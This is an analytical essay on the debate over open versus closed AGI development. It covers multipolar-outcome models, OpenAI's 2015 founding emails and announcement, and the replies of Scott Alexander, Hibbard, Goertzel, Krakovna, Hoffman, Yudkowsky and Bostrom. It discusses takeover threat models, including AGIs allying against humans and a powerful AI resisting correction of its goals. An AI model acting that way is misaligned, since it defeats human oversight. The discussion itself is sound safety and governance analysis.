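Bostrom conceded that the control problem might in some ways become simpler if a new AI enters a stable society that already contains law-abiding superintelligences. This resembles the argument for a community of AGIs, but it applies only once such a society exists, so the first AGIs would have to become law-abiding without its help.

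### Are many AGIs still safer than one?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argued in a draft paper that multipolar outcomes, despite their dangers, are probably safer than the dominance of a single AGI. Suppose only one AGI in ten is aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AGI defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that it is aligned. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Even without a majority, humans might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do in international politics.

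This argument holds even if the majority is not good, a case in which Goertzel and Pitt's community would fail, but only if the harmful nine-tenths stay divided. In a post listed on the Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* page, Thane Ruthenis argued that AGIs with conflicting aims might instead ally against humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledged that if the AGIs fought long wars, humanity could die as a "civilian casualty", and that it might then be safer to gamble once on a single ruler. They tentatively judged a multipolar world the better choice on balance.

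They also asked how likely such a world is. In their simplest model, the first AGI attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defense as soon as it can. The first wins if its attack time is shorter than the second's defense time plus the lag between the two. If an attack takes 100 days, a defense 50 and the lag is 51, the attack comes on day 100, one day before the defense is ready. If scarce resources make both take 50% longer, the attack comes on day 150, but the defense is ready on day 126 and both AGIs survive. The length of takeoff does not matter in this model because it is the same for both AGIs, so the first AGI's advantage comes from its head start.

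The result is discouraging for anyone who wants many AGIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cited research suggesting that cyberattackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, since an attacker may need only one weakness that the defender has missed. Defenders may catch up when both invest more. The two philosophers provisionally thought it fairly likely that defense takes longer than attack and that the lag is longer than the attack, the two conditions that guarantee a single winner.

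They suggested several ways to improve the odds. Developers could find and fix weaknesses before release, or limit the resources an AGI can use. If AGIs depended on trade with one another, an attacker would lose more if its attack failed. More AGI projects would also shorten the lag between competitors. Open research might shorten it too, by letting the second project catch up sooner. But the model has only two AGIs, so it leaves out the danger that a third, more careless group also catches up.

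## OpenAI's founding reasons in 2015

Goertzel and Pitt hoped that many AGIs would restrain one another, but they had only a small open-source project for pursuing the idea. In December 2015 a far richer group launched OpenAI for partly similar reasons. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises startups, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. Musk later sued Altman, and the lawsuit made public many of the founders' emails, which do not always match their public statements.

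### Altman first asked for regulation

Early in 2015 Altman wrote a two-part blog post about superhuman machine intelligence, which he called "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. He thought progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", though the change might also be too gradual for people to notice.

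In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the United States and all other governments to regulate machine intelligence. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered the post in the first week of March. Altman proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose how they built them. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, approve each round of self-improvement by hand and let outsiders review parts of the code. He doubted that such rules would prevent anything except accidents.

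He also wanted a special rule requiring the first superhuman system to avoid harming humanity and to detect any others under development without acting against them. By contrast, the AGI Nanny that Goertzel and Pitt considered was meant to block more advanced AGI.

Neither post mentions open-source AI or a world of many AIs. In March Altman was thinking mainly about the first superhuman system, and he wanted governments to control how it came about.

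### The emails: someone other than Google

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and recruit many of the top fifty people in the field. The technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit, and the project would support all regulation.

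Even if nobody can stop AI from being built, it does not follow that Altman should help build it. He would also need to show that his project would be safer than Google's and that a new competitor would not make everyone hurry, and the email argues for neither. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought in 2014, was about to make massive counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so OpenAI was already competing for talent.

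On June 24, a month after the first email, Altman proposed a mission to create "the first general AI" and use it for individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". His email is the earliest of these documents to connect safety with wide distribution. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was unclear what that meant, a group of five would decide, and Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook. The group would also keep discussing which work to open-source and which to withhold. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

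This plan would eventually distribute AGI, but one laboratory would build it first, and five people would settle the hard questions about its use. Goertzel and Pitt distrusted self-appointed groups of this kind, even if their members were saints, and wanted outsiders to take part while the AGI was still being built. In 2017, OpenAI's founders fought bitterly over who should control the laboratory.

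Altman still wanted regulation, but in the same June email he suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way before releasing a public letter on the subject. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The founders had therefore planned a limit on openness three weeks before they announced OpenAI.

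### The announcement and its two wordings

Greg Brockman, former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, signed the December 11 announcement with the rest of the team. In *OpenAI Announced*, Brockman and Sutskever (2015) described a non-profit research company that could put "a good outcome for all" ahead of its own interest because it had no shareholders. They said it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do if people "built or used" it incorrectly, a concern that covers both loss of control and misuse.

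OpenAI promised only modest openness in its founding announcement. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. It did not promise to release all its code, and it did not mention the weights of trained models.

Brockman and Sutskever reported that the funders had committed $1 billion, of which the company expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The number came from Musk, who wrote in a November email that OpenAI needed a much bigger figure than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He insisted that the billion was real and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not. In a 2023 post quoted by Fortune (2023), he put his own donations at about $100 million.

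The best-known sentence of the announcement exists in two versions, one with the word "safely" and one without. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (December 12, 2015) and Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* have the same wording. The version on the company's website (OpenAI, 2015) now reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

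The shorter version also dates back to the launch. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) quoted it that day, and Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quoted it six days later. Musk and Altman had exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs on December 8, and both drafts included "as broadly as possible" but did not mention safety.

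If the founders' commitment includes the word "safely," a laboratory that withholds a dangerous system is keeping its promise. Without that word, withholding the system looks like a departure from the founding purpose, which the founders would have to justify on other grounds.

Soon after the launch, the founding team gave different accounts of how open OpenAI would be. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member, was more careful when the science writer Shelly Fan asked him, in *Inside OpenAI* (Fan, 2015), what would happen if OpenAI found an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence. Karpathy compared it to the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which had recently led scientists to meet to discuss its ethics, and said, "We are not obligated to share everything". He called the company's name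 "a misnomer" in that respect, though he said it would share by default.

Karpathy's account fits the emails better than Altman's. In 2023 Musk wrote that he had named the company "Open" AI because it was open source, and that it was meant as a counterweight to Google. The emails support his claim about Google, but in June 2015 he had agreed to a plan in which some work might stay closed.

### The argument in six steps

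None of the founding documents contains the whole argument. Put together from the emails, the announcement and the interviews, it has six steps:

1. Nobody can stop people from developing AI.
2. If nobody else acts, a large company such as Google may get there first and control the result, and its incentives may not match the interests of humanity.
3. A well-funded non-profit can compete with that company without having to enrich shareholders.
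4. The non-profit should normally share its work, so that other people can build on it.
5. Many people will then have powerful AI, and each person's AI will be an extension of that person's will.
6. Most people are good, so their AIs together will stop the occasional bad actor. Nothing could stop a single dominant AI that went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

Most of the steps have a counterpart in the earlier case for open-source AGI.

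| Step in 2015 | Counterpart, 2008 to 2012 | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody can stop AI | Goertzel and Pitt expected a ban to fail | Little |
| 2. Google may get there first | Hibbard, and Goertzel and Pitt, feared any secretive elite | One named company is the main worry |
| 3. A rich non-profit should compete | OpenCog, a small open-source project | Pledges of $1 billion and highly paid researchers |
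| 4. Share by default | Hibbard wanted the law to require open designs | Sharing is voluntary, and its aim is wide access |
| 5. AI extends each person's will | Goertzel and Pitt wanted AGI tied to a worldwide network of people and computers | The link is to individuals |
| 6. Many AIs stop the bad one | Goertzel and Pitt proposed a community of AGIs | Safety depends on good users more than on well-taught AGIs |

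Karpathy worried about big for-profit companies dominating AI, while Musk worried about DeepMind in particular. Karpathy told Fan that a big for-profit company should perhaps not have a huge lead or a monopoly. Even a 1 percent chance of some "crazy and groundbreaking" development sounded scary to him if a few companies would then own the technology. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that its victory would be bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Karpathy, however, thought that OpenAI's own general vision was most similar to DeepMind's.

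Hibbard, like Goertzel and Pitt, valued open code because outsiders could find its mistakes. OpenAI's founders hardly used this argument in 2015, although Altman had suggested outside code reviews in March. They also did not use the older argument that a guarantee of safety is impossible. They focused on who would have AI and said much less about how to make an AI behave well. Shortly after the launch, Karpathy said the team was "not currently actively working on AI safety", even though Altman had told Musk in June that safety should be a first-class requirement.

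Step 5 might seem to fill this gap, because an AI that only carries out its owner's will has no aims of its own that could go wrong. Musk told Levy that he wanted each person to be "essentially symbiotic with AI", instead of facing a large central intelligence that was "kind of an other". His examples were email, social media and phone apps, which people use without thinking of them as separate beings. *OpenAI*, an article in the electronics magazine Elektor, discusses the interview alongside Bostrom's control problem.

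An email program is obedient because it cannot plan or pursue goals, so Musk's examples do not show that a system able to do most intellectual work would remain an extension of its owner. Altman had written in March that nobody yet knew how to implement rules against harming people. If developers did succeed, people would still come into conflict, since owners who want incompatible things would each have a powerful AI. As Elektor put it, AI would then be as good and as bad for humanity as people already are for one another. Goertzel and Pitt had looked for a way to combine different people's values into a whole that most of them could accept. Musk's draft of the announcement spoke of a future "desired by the sum of humanity", but the founders did not explain how to combine conflicting desires.

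### What Altman's answer to "Dr. Evil" leaves out

The claim that AIs would police one another comes from Altman in the interview with Levy in the online magazine Backchannel, and does not appear in the announcement. Musk began by describing two schools of thought, one favoring many AIs and one favoring a small number, and said "probably many is good". Levy then asked, "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?"

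Musk called this an excellent question that the founders had debated "quite a bit". Altman replied that most humans are good and that together they can contain the bad ones. He expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He contrasted this with a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else", which nothing could counteract if it went off the rails or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

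Altman did not deny that OpenAI would be helping Dr. Evil. Goertzel and Pitt had taken some comfort in terrorists rarely knowing how to turn published research into working technology. Altman's defense allows for a competent Dr. Evil, but it relies entirely on other users to stop him.

His comparison is also uneven. He compared a world of many AIs, most of them in good hands, with a single AI that has malfunctioned or come under a villain's control. He did not consider a single AI under careful control, or a world of many AIs in which the good ones fail to stop an attack. Choosing between the two worlds would require estimating how likely each of these outcomes is.

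Like the community of AGIs, Altman's defense depends on its members having similar power, which publishing code does not ensure by itself. Brockman acknowledged the need for similar power in March 2016, in draft answers for a magazine's fact checker. He wrote that agents with "about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, but that he "wouldn't claim we have all the answers".

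A majority of good users may also not be enough if a single attack can do great damage. Suppose one user in a hundred is malicious, and each malicious user has a 1 percent chance of getting past everyone's defenses. Among 1,000 users there are ten attackers, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent. Among 100,000 users there are 1,000 attackers, and at least one is almost certain to succeed, even though good users still outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. The example assumes that the attacks are independent and that defenses do not improve as the number of users grows, though they might.

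The single AI that Altman feared would need an enormous lead, and a billionfold advantage takes about thirty doublings. If its power doubled every year while its rivals stood still, gaining that lead would take thirty years, leaving them plenty of time to react. If its power doubled every day, the same lead would take a month. This scenario is therefore most plausible in a fast takeoff, which is also when having many AIs helps least.

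Altman also told Levy that people who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share the result, so the forum critics' objection about secret refinements applied to his plan. If many users built on the same published system, a mistake by OpenAI could also affect all their AIs at once.

### Did the founders get the idea from the AGI builders?

One indirect link between OpenAI and the earlier debate is Luke Muehlhauser, whom Altman thanked, among others, for reading drafts of his posts. In January 2012, as executive director of the Singularity Institute, Muehlhauser had begun a published debate with Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts with points on which the two agreed, including that humans can enhance themselves by merging with technology. Muehlhauser therefore knew Goertzel's views at first hand, but the posts he read for Altman were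 about regulation and contain no argument for openness or for many AIs.

The other link is Bostrom's book, which Altman recommended and which discusses multipolar outcomes at length. It could have introduced him to the question, but Bostrom, the only author on AGI risk whom Altman is known to have praised that year, was skeptical of such outcomes.

Altman's two posts, the announcement and the founders' 2015 planning emails do not mention Goertzel, Hibbard or OpenCog. This is weak evidence that the founders were not influenced by them, since people seldom cite sources in press releases or emails. Musk's remark about two schools of thought suggests that he knew of an existing debate, but he did not say who had taken part in it.

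There is some evidence that the founders worked out the argument themselves. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of a dinner where they discussed whether a few AI systems under corporate control would be safer than many independent ones. They decided in favor of many competing systems, which would act as checks on one another. According to the account, this was why Musk wanted OpenAI to be open, and he told Levy that the best defense against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". The account is second-hand, and the founders may still have been influenced by what they had read.

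OpenAI's founders seem more likely to have reached the argument independently. Open-source software and political checks and balances were familiar ideas in Silicon Valley, and anyone who applied them to AI could arrive at much the same argument. Altman used the phrase "off the rails", as Goertzel and Pitt had, but the phrase is too common to prove anything. The 2008 and 2012 papers resemble OpenAI's reasoning, but none of these documents shows that a founder had read the papers.

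Goertzel did not claim any influence either. On an undated web page, written soon after Google released its TensorFlow software, he listed OpenAI along with Hibbard's paper and his own. He welcomed OpenAI but warned that it was "not (currently) committed to open and transparent development for the long term". He was right. Altman's email about the bylaws, which Goertzel could not have seen, already provided for exceptions, and in January 2016 Sutskever told the other founders that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI. OpenAI later said on a public page about its mission that it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

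## The objection that open AI helps the careless

On December 17, 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?" on his blog, Slate Star Codex. OpenAI's founders feared that one company or villain would control a powerful AI. Alexander thought they should worry instead that nobody would control it, which he believed sharing the research would make more likely. The essay reached the founders within weeks. Hibbard answered it in March 2016, and Goertzel took up the same objection four days later.

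### A bomb that anyone can build

Alexander began with an invented history in which some rich and influential people in the 1910s worry that the first nation to build an atomic bomb will rule the world. They pay for their own research and learn that the bomb needs uranium, which is so scarce that one nation could corner the supply. They keep working until they find a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from Model T engine parts. But if the builder makes any mistake, it explodes on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere. Pleased that no nation can now monopolize the bomb, they send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

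In this story, people who don't want to destroy anything cause a disaster by mistake. The more people build the bomb, the sooner one of them makes a mistake. Altman's assurance that good users outnumber bad ones does not address this danger.

The parable cannot show that AI resembles the bomb, because Alexander chose the bomb's properties. The bomb is cheap, one mistake with it is fatal, and nobody can repair the damage. He argued separately that mistakes with AI could be fatal and irreparable, but he said little about the cost of AI, which became Hibbard's main point.

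### From Dr. Evil to Dr. Amoral

Alexander thought Levy's question about Dr. Evil rested on a mistaken assumption that someone could "use" a superhuman AI like an appliance. A villain who could make such a system obey him would have solved the hardest part of the problem. Alexander joked that the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory".

He proposed a race between two other characters. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral does not worry about this and wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped for an unfair one, in which the best researchers all joined Dr. Good and gave her a lead long enough for testing. She loses that lead if she publishes her work. In his example, she works out the principles of AI and wisely delays building it,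 but Dr. Amoral downloads the results she posted online and runs the AI on his supercomputer.

Like the forum critics who had warned that the hastiest group acts first, Alexander concluded that openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace. Suppose that developers who receive a complete design would each independently test it for anything from zero to 24 months, with every length equally likely, and that the first launch settles the outcome. The average wait before that launch is 12 months with one developer, four months with five, and one month with 23. The wait shrinks even if no developer is more reckless than before, because a larger group is more likely to include someone in a hurry.

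Bostrom made the point more briefly in April 2016, when he told *Wired* that if a button could do great harm to the world, it would be wrong to give it to everyone. The article, *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*, described a plan to eventually share most, and perhaps all, of OpenAI's research. The button comparison fits a finished system that anyone can switch on better than it fits a research paper, which the reader still has to turn into something that works.

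### What the argument depends on

Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if takeoff was slow. People would then have time to adjust the many AIs that would probably result, and the important question would be who controlled them. But he gave reasons to expect that takeoff would be fast and that AI would be hard to control.

His main evidence for a fast takeoff was evolution. Going from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears took about twenty million years, but going from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. He suspected that researchers need to discover only a few principles, perhaps enough to build an AI as clever as a cow, and can then reach human level and beyond by simulating more neurons. In that case, giving everyone an AI would do little good, because people would lose control of all of them soon after the first useful one appeared.

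The evolutionary evidence shows that abilities can grow quickly, but it gives little support to the idea that extra neurons are enough. People who hunted with spears tens of thousands of years ago had brains about as large as ours, so nuclear weapons came from accumulated knowledge rather than larger brains.

Alexander used Google Maps to illustrate the difficulty of controlling AI. Google's engineers have worked on it for years and millions of people use it daily, yet it still occasionally directs someone off a cliff. Google can correct the program, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist having its goals corrected. Its makers would have to find the faults while the system was still weak, then make sure it stayed safe as it grew. If they publish the weak version, somebody else can scale it up before they finish.

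Hard control explains why a careless developer would cause a disaster, and fast takeoff explains why nobody would be able to undo it. Together they give four cases:

| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Sharing keeps one owner from gaining too much power | Careless developers cause accidents, but others may have time to stop them |
| **Fast takeoff** | Whoever is first gains enormous power, so publishing may help Dr. Evil | A careless developer's AI escapes control before anyone can respond |

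In his summary, Alexander compared only slow takeoff with easy control and fast takeoff with hard control. He mentioned fast takeoff with easy control in passing, granting that Dr. Evil would then be a real threat, and saw this as another reason not to publish. He did not discuss slow takeoff with hard control, where the result depends on whether anyone can find and stop a careless developer in time.

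Scott Alexander seems to have become less confident after publishing his Slate Star Codex essay. In the copy on the Future of Life Institute's website, dated the day the essay appeared, he wrote that he thought we live in a world where AI becomes superhuman very quickly and is very hard to control without preparation. In the version now on his blog, he only asks what happens if we do. The firmer version is probably the original, because a reader's comment on the blog repeats a phrase found only in the institute's copy. The milder version can still support his conclusion, but only if the benefits of openness are too small to justify the risk.

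### How bad would a monopoly be?

Alexander considered the outcomes that the founders might be trying to prevent and found none bad enough to justify the risk of open AI. People once feared that Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. Rich people might get better AI, but software costs almost nothing to copy. Governments can break up or regulate a company, and would notice a rival long before it matched them. An AI could defeat a government only by growing too quickly for the government to react, and he had already argued that sharing does not help in a takeoff that fast. Even Google ruling the world seemed to him far better than extinction.

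This reasoning leaves out the outcome Hibbard feared most, in which a company gains power slowly by influencing voters and regulators for years without confronting the state. Free internet services already earned their money by helping clients sell products and promote political candidates. A future AI could slip persuasion into ordinary conversation and create subtle peer pressure, until whoever ran it controlled society. Hibbard also thought AI was so complex that the industry could end up controlling its own regulators.

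He thought the Volkswagen emissions scandal showed why code should be public. Volkswagen could lie about what its software did because the code was a trade secret. Open code would make such deception harder, though inspectors with a legal right to read the code might also catch it.

Alexander ended less certain than he began. Musk and Altman had read Bostrom, so he thought they might know something he did not. People in the field had also given him the impression of a heated race, and he wondered whether OpenAI was an act of desperation by a Dr. Good who had fallen behind. He hoped its leaders had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. He had no way to know that the founders had planned such a rule for their bylaws.

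### Hibbard's answer: few can build it, and others will notice

Hibbard was already campaigning for openness in March 2016. *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues, 2016) called on developers to disclose how their AI works and what they use it for. An accompanying petition, *Transparent AI* (Hibbard, Baladis and colleagues), asked people to endorse open development as the best option "based on our current state of knowledge". iCog Labs, a technology firm in Addis Ababa, put the petition online.

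Like Alexander, Goertzel and his co-writers feared that competition would make developers careless, but they concluded that openness would reduce the danger. They argued that groups that feel they are falling behind may put the public at risk, and that transparency would let people see the danger and act. They also hoped that researchers who corrected one another's code would come to feel like one community, and that people in poorer countries could adapt the technology without waiting for a corporation to profit from it. But transparency would not expose developers who kept their work secret, as Dr. Amoral would.

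Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, raised a related objection in *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016), an online discussion that Hibbard had started. She wanted transparency about how AI works and what people use it for, but thought releasing the code of advanced AI would be dangerous because the code might be full of bugs and laypeople or bad actors could get hold of it.

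Hibbard's essay came out the next day. He expected the first human-level AI to need so much computing power that only a few institutions could run it. The winner of the race would already be using its hardware fairly efficiently, so neither its resources nor its efficiency could suddenly multiply. He also repeated his 2008 point that an AI has to learn from contact with the world. He concluded that a fast takeoff was unlikely and that a project would be hard to keep secret. Dr. Amoral might learn something from open code, he wrote, but governments could find and stop him if the public demanded it, and AI would be good at detecting secret AIs.

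Hibbard added an argument from biology. Among mammals, brain volume varies by a factor of ten thousand, yet the number of steps from one neuron to another stays at about 2.6 because neurons in larger brains have more connections. To grow, an AI built on the same principle would need more connections per neuron as well as more neurons. Hibbard said only that this might slow its growth, and computers may not have to copy the wiring of brains.

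Hibbard's strongest point is about cost. In the earlier calculation, 23 developers with the design left an average of one month for testing. If only three of them have enough hardware to run it, the average rises to six months. That helps, but a single developer would take an average of twelve months, and one of the three may be Dr. Amoral. Hibbard's plan also needs governments willing to act against a rich company, or against their own secret programs.

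In a later essay, *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, he argued that algorithms give bad actors only a modest advantage because their systems also need data about the world, and gathering it would expose them. How exposed they would be depends on the kind of data. A developer can copy an enormous amount of text from the internet without attracting much attention, but an AI that has to learn by dealing with people and physical objects is easier to notice.

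Hibbard's hardest question for Alexander was "how do we know 'Dr. Good' really is good?" Alexander had defined her as careful, so she was certain to use her lead for testing. Real laboratories only claim to be careful, and outsiders cannot check the claim if the work is secret. Alexander might reply that a developer who may not be good is still better than one known to be amoral. That would be a reasonable answer to a proposal to publish everything, but it gives no reason to keep Dr. Good's safety tests secret.

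Hibbard defended openness but rejected the multipolar half of OpenAI's case. Alexander had allowed that a slow takeoff would probably produce many AIs of similar power. "I don't think so," Hibbard wrote. He expected a few large AIs to shape the world, because the hardware would be too expensive for most developers and the first systems would earn money to pay for more intelligence, which would earn more money. Since Altman's "many, many AIs" would not be there to stop a bad one, Hibbard wanted openness for another reason, to let the public supervise the few organizations that mattered. In *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent*, written after AI experts had called for a pause in research, he thought a pause unlikely and again asked developers for transparency.

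### Goertzel's answer: openness changes what gets built

Goertzel replied in *Transparent AGI* on March 20, 2016. He conceded that any particular AGI might be safer in the hands of a well-chosen group than in everyone's. That would depend on how good the group was, how many clever but malicious or irresponsible people were active, how much computing power the system needed, and whether the rest of the world would start a fight over the secret.

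But he thought this comparison was misleading because it assumed that open and closed projects would produce the same AGI. He expected an open project to produce a better one because its contributors would be more varied and would have no commercial goal leading them to overlook risks. If a small group of careful experts could do better still, it could copy the open code and perfect its own version.

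He therefore asked people to weigh three dangers: malicious people getting hold of an AGI, a well-meaning group making a mistake, and a group with narrow commercial or military aims making a mistake. Openness probably makes the first more likely, but he believed it makes the other two less likely, especially the last. Secrecy around a military AGI might also provoke an arms race.

Goertzel said that neither he nor his opponents had a "knockout argument". His case depends on the claim that openness produces safer AGI, and his main evidence was the quality of large open-source projects such as Linux. Those projects can fix faults after release, but Alexander was worried about a first version that nobody could fix. Careful experts may copy the open code, but the less careful Dr. Amoral may copy it too and will finish sooner.

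He did identify an important reason for the disagreement. If AGI depends on one simple trick that gives whoever knows it a dramatic advantage, there is a reasonable argument for secrecy, provided one trusts the people who know the trick. If AGI needs many parts and years of gradual improvement, its design will leak as employees change jobs, and a large community can contribute more to it. Alexander's scenario, in which a cow-level AI is improved by adding neurons, is close to the first case. The leading systems of the 2020s don't fit either case well, because their basic method is short and public but using it takes enormous computing power.

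Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, looked for a position between the two camps. She thought papers and data were more useful to science than code and less dangerous, since even experts find it hard to reproduce a system from its description. She opposed releasing everything needed to run an AGI, because anyone with enough computing power could start it and it might copy itself across the internet. Developers could instead publish the objective function, the part of the program that defines what the AI tries to achieve, so that the public could check whose values the AGI serves, and withhold the code that pursues it.

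This would meet part of Hibbard's demand without giving Dr. Amoral a working machine. It is less useful for language models, which developers first train to predict the next word in a text. Publishing that objective would reveal very little about a model's values, which depend heavily on the training data and later adjustments.

### A race without publication

Alexander and his critics argued about what OpenAI should share. Benjamin Hoffman (2017) objected in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI would do harm even if it shared nothing. He thought DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work, but that each laboratory had a reason to hurry once OpenAI became a credible competitor. Each would trust itself more than the other, so if one saw the other skipping precautions, it might rush to release its own unfinished AI as the safer choice. In his view, publication made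 matters worse by helping more competitors, some of whom might not care about safety at all.

The argument applies only if the two laboratories were on the way to superintelligence, and Hoffman thought they probably were not. If they were not, he considered their published research a public good. But Open Philanthropy, a foundation, had made its largest grant ever to OpenAI in return for a seat on the board, and Hoffman feared that OpenAI would draw money, talent and attention away from groups that worked only on long-term safety.

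Hibbard's question applies here too, because Hoffman's argument assumes that DeepMind would have used its lead to be careful. If Musk was right to distrust DeepMind, creating a competitor might have justified some extra haste. But Hoffman's reasoning still matters to someone who shares that distrust, because a company that was untrustworthy without a rival is unlikely to become more careful under competitive pressure.

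Yudkowsky's criticism was much harsher. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and damaged a "nascent spirit of cooperation". Readers debated the second phrase in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* (2021). According to Big Think, he later told the journalist Ezra Klein that on the day of the launch he realized humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this". In an undated remark reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he said that the founders had worried about secret elites getting AI when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it.

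This is also his answer to the idea that many good AIs will stop the bad ones. When a host of the Bankless podcast suggested it in 2023, Yudkowsky replied, according to the *Full Transcript*, that nobody knew how to create even one good AI. He expected the first very powerful AI to kill everyone before anybody learned how. He compared AI to a laundry detergent that produces gold until someone piles up too much of it and the atmosphere catches fire. Nobody can calculate in advance how much is too much. Unlike Alexander's Model T bomb, the detergent is dangerous only when an enormous quantity is in one place. Yudkowsky said that if he had complete control over AI research, he would shut down the large clusters of AI chips. Hibbard disagreed with him about almost everything else, but also thought that dangerous AI would need a lot of hardware, which governments could look for.

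The complaint about cooperation is hard to judge because nobody knows what would have happened without OpenAI. One participant in the 2021 discussion doubted that cooperation would have lasted the six years even without OpenAI. Another thought OpenAI had made the race worse by bringing in more laboratories sooner and by creating public pressure on every laboratory to publish, but accepted that more laboratories would probably have appeared eventually.

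A third participant argued that publication slows a race, because a laboratory whose rivals always publish knows it will be at most a few weeks or months behind and so has time to work on safety. The participant compared this to inspections under nuclear arms treaties, which let each side see what the other is doing. The argument holds only if a lag of some months is tolerable, as it would be in a slow takeoff but not in a fast one. Another participant replied that the leading laboratories could inform one another privately when AGI was near, without giving the design to everyone else. The defender of publication answered that rivals would not trust one another at the last moment without a history of sharing.

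## Which kinds of openness speed up a race

The dispute over OpenAI was mostly about publishing research results and code. In 2016 Bostrom judged that this could become dangerous shortly before very advanced AI arrives, whereas publishing safety methods and goals would help throughout. His main reason was that a developer needs a lead over its rivals to stop and do safety work. He and two colleagues had already built a mathematical model in which the danger grows as that lead shrinks.

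### Bostrom's verdict on each kind

Bostrom thought almost any form of openness was good in the short run. Code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so publishing them lets more people use the best existing techniques. In 2016 he expected only a small gain, because researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already presented much of their work in public.

Over a somewhat longer period, openness can weaken the incentive to do research, since a company earns less from an idea that its competitors can use for free. Some incentives would remain, because the inventor has a head start in applying the idea and may own something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a mining company finds a way to reach ore in its own deposits. Good researchers also prefer employers that let them publish. He concluded that one laboratory choosing to publish more would plausibly speed up AI research,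 but he could not tell what a rule requiring everyone to publish would do.

His long-run verdicts differ from one kind of openness to the next:

| What a developer publishes | Long-run verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Harmful close to advanced AI, mostly harmless long before it | Rivals catch up, and the leader can no longer afford to slow down |
| Data | Much like science and code | Many data sets suit only one application, and some contain private information |
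| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good | Outsiders can use and improve them |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but the race may intensify |
| Goals, values and governance | Good | Rivals have less reason to fear a project whose aims they share |

The effect of sharing science and code depends on timing. Anything a laboratory publishes decades before advanced AI would have spread anyway by the time it matters. A project could therefore start open and close later, much as Sutskever had suggested to OpenAI's other founders. But Bostrom saw a drawback in keeping that option. People who hope openness will prevent a monopoly need to know that it will last, and a laboratory that can reverse its policy cannot credibly promise to share.

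Outsiders may help more with safety than with capability. A developer soon finds out whether its AI can do a task, but can keep believing it is safe until something goes wrong. Outsiders have less reason for optimism, so they can correct this bias. They may also be more willing to work on safety because everyone benefits from it. Bostrom noted that the argument reverses for an unusually careful and altruistic team, because less careful outsiders could distract it. He added that most teams will believe they are unusually careful whether or not they are.

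Publishing capabilities and publishing code can also have opposite effects on government control. If officials know what a laboratory's AI can do, they can see when to take over the project. Once the code is public, they have less to take over, because people in many countries already have it.

### Why the leader needs time

Bostrom imagined a control method that takes six months to design and test, and that developers can only start on once the rest of the AI works. A laboratory eight months ahead of its rivals could finish this work and still launch first. If publication cuts its lead to two months, a rival that skips the work can launch four months before the careful laboratory is ready.

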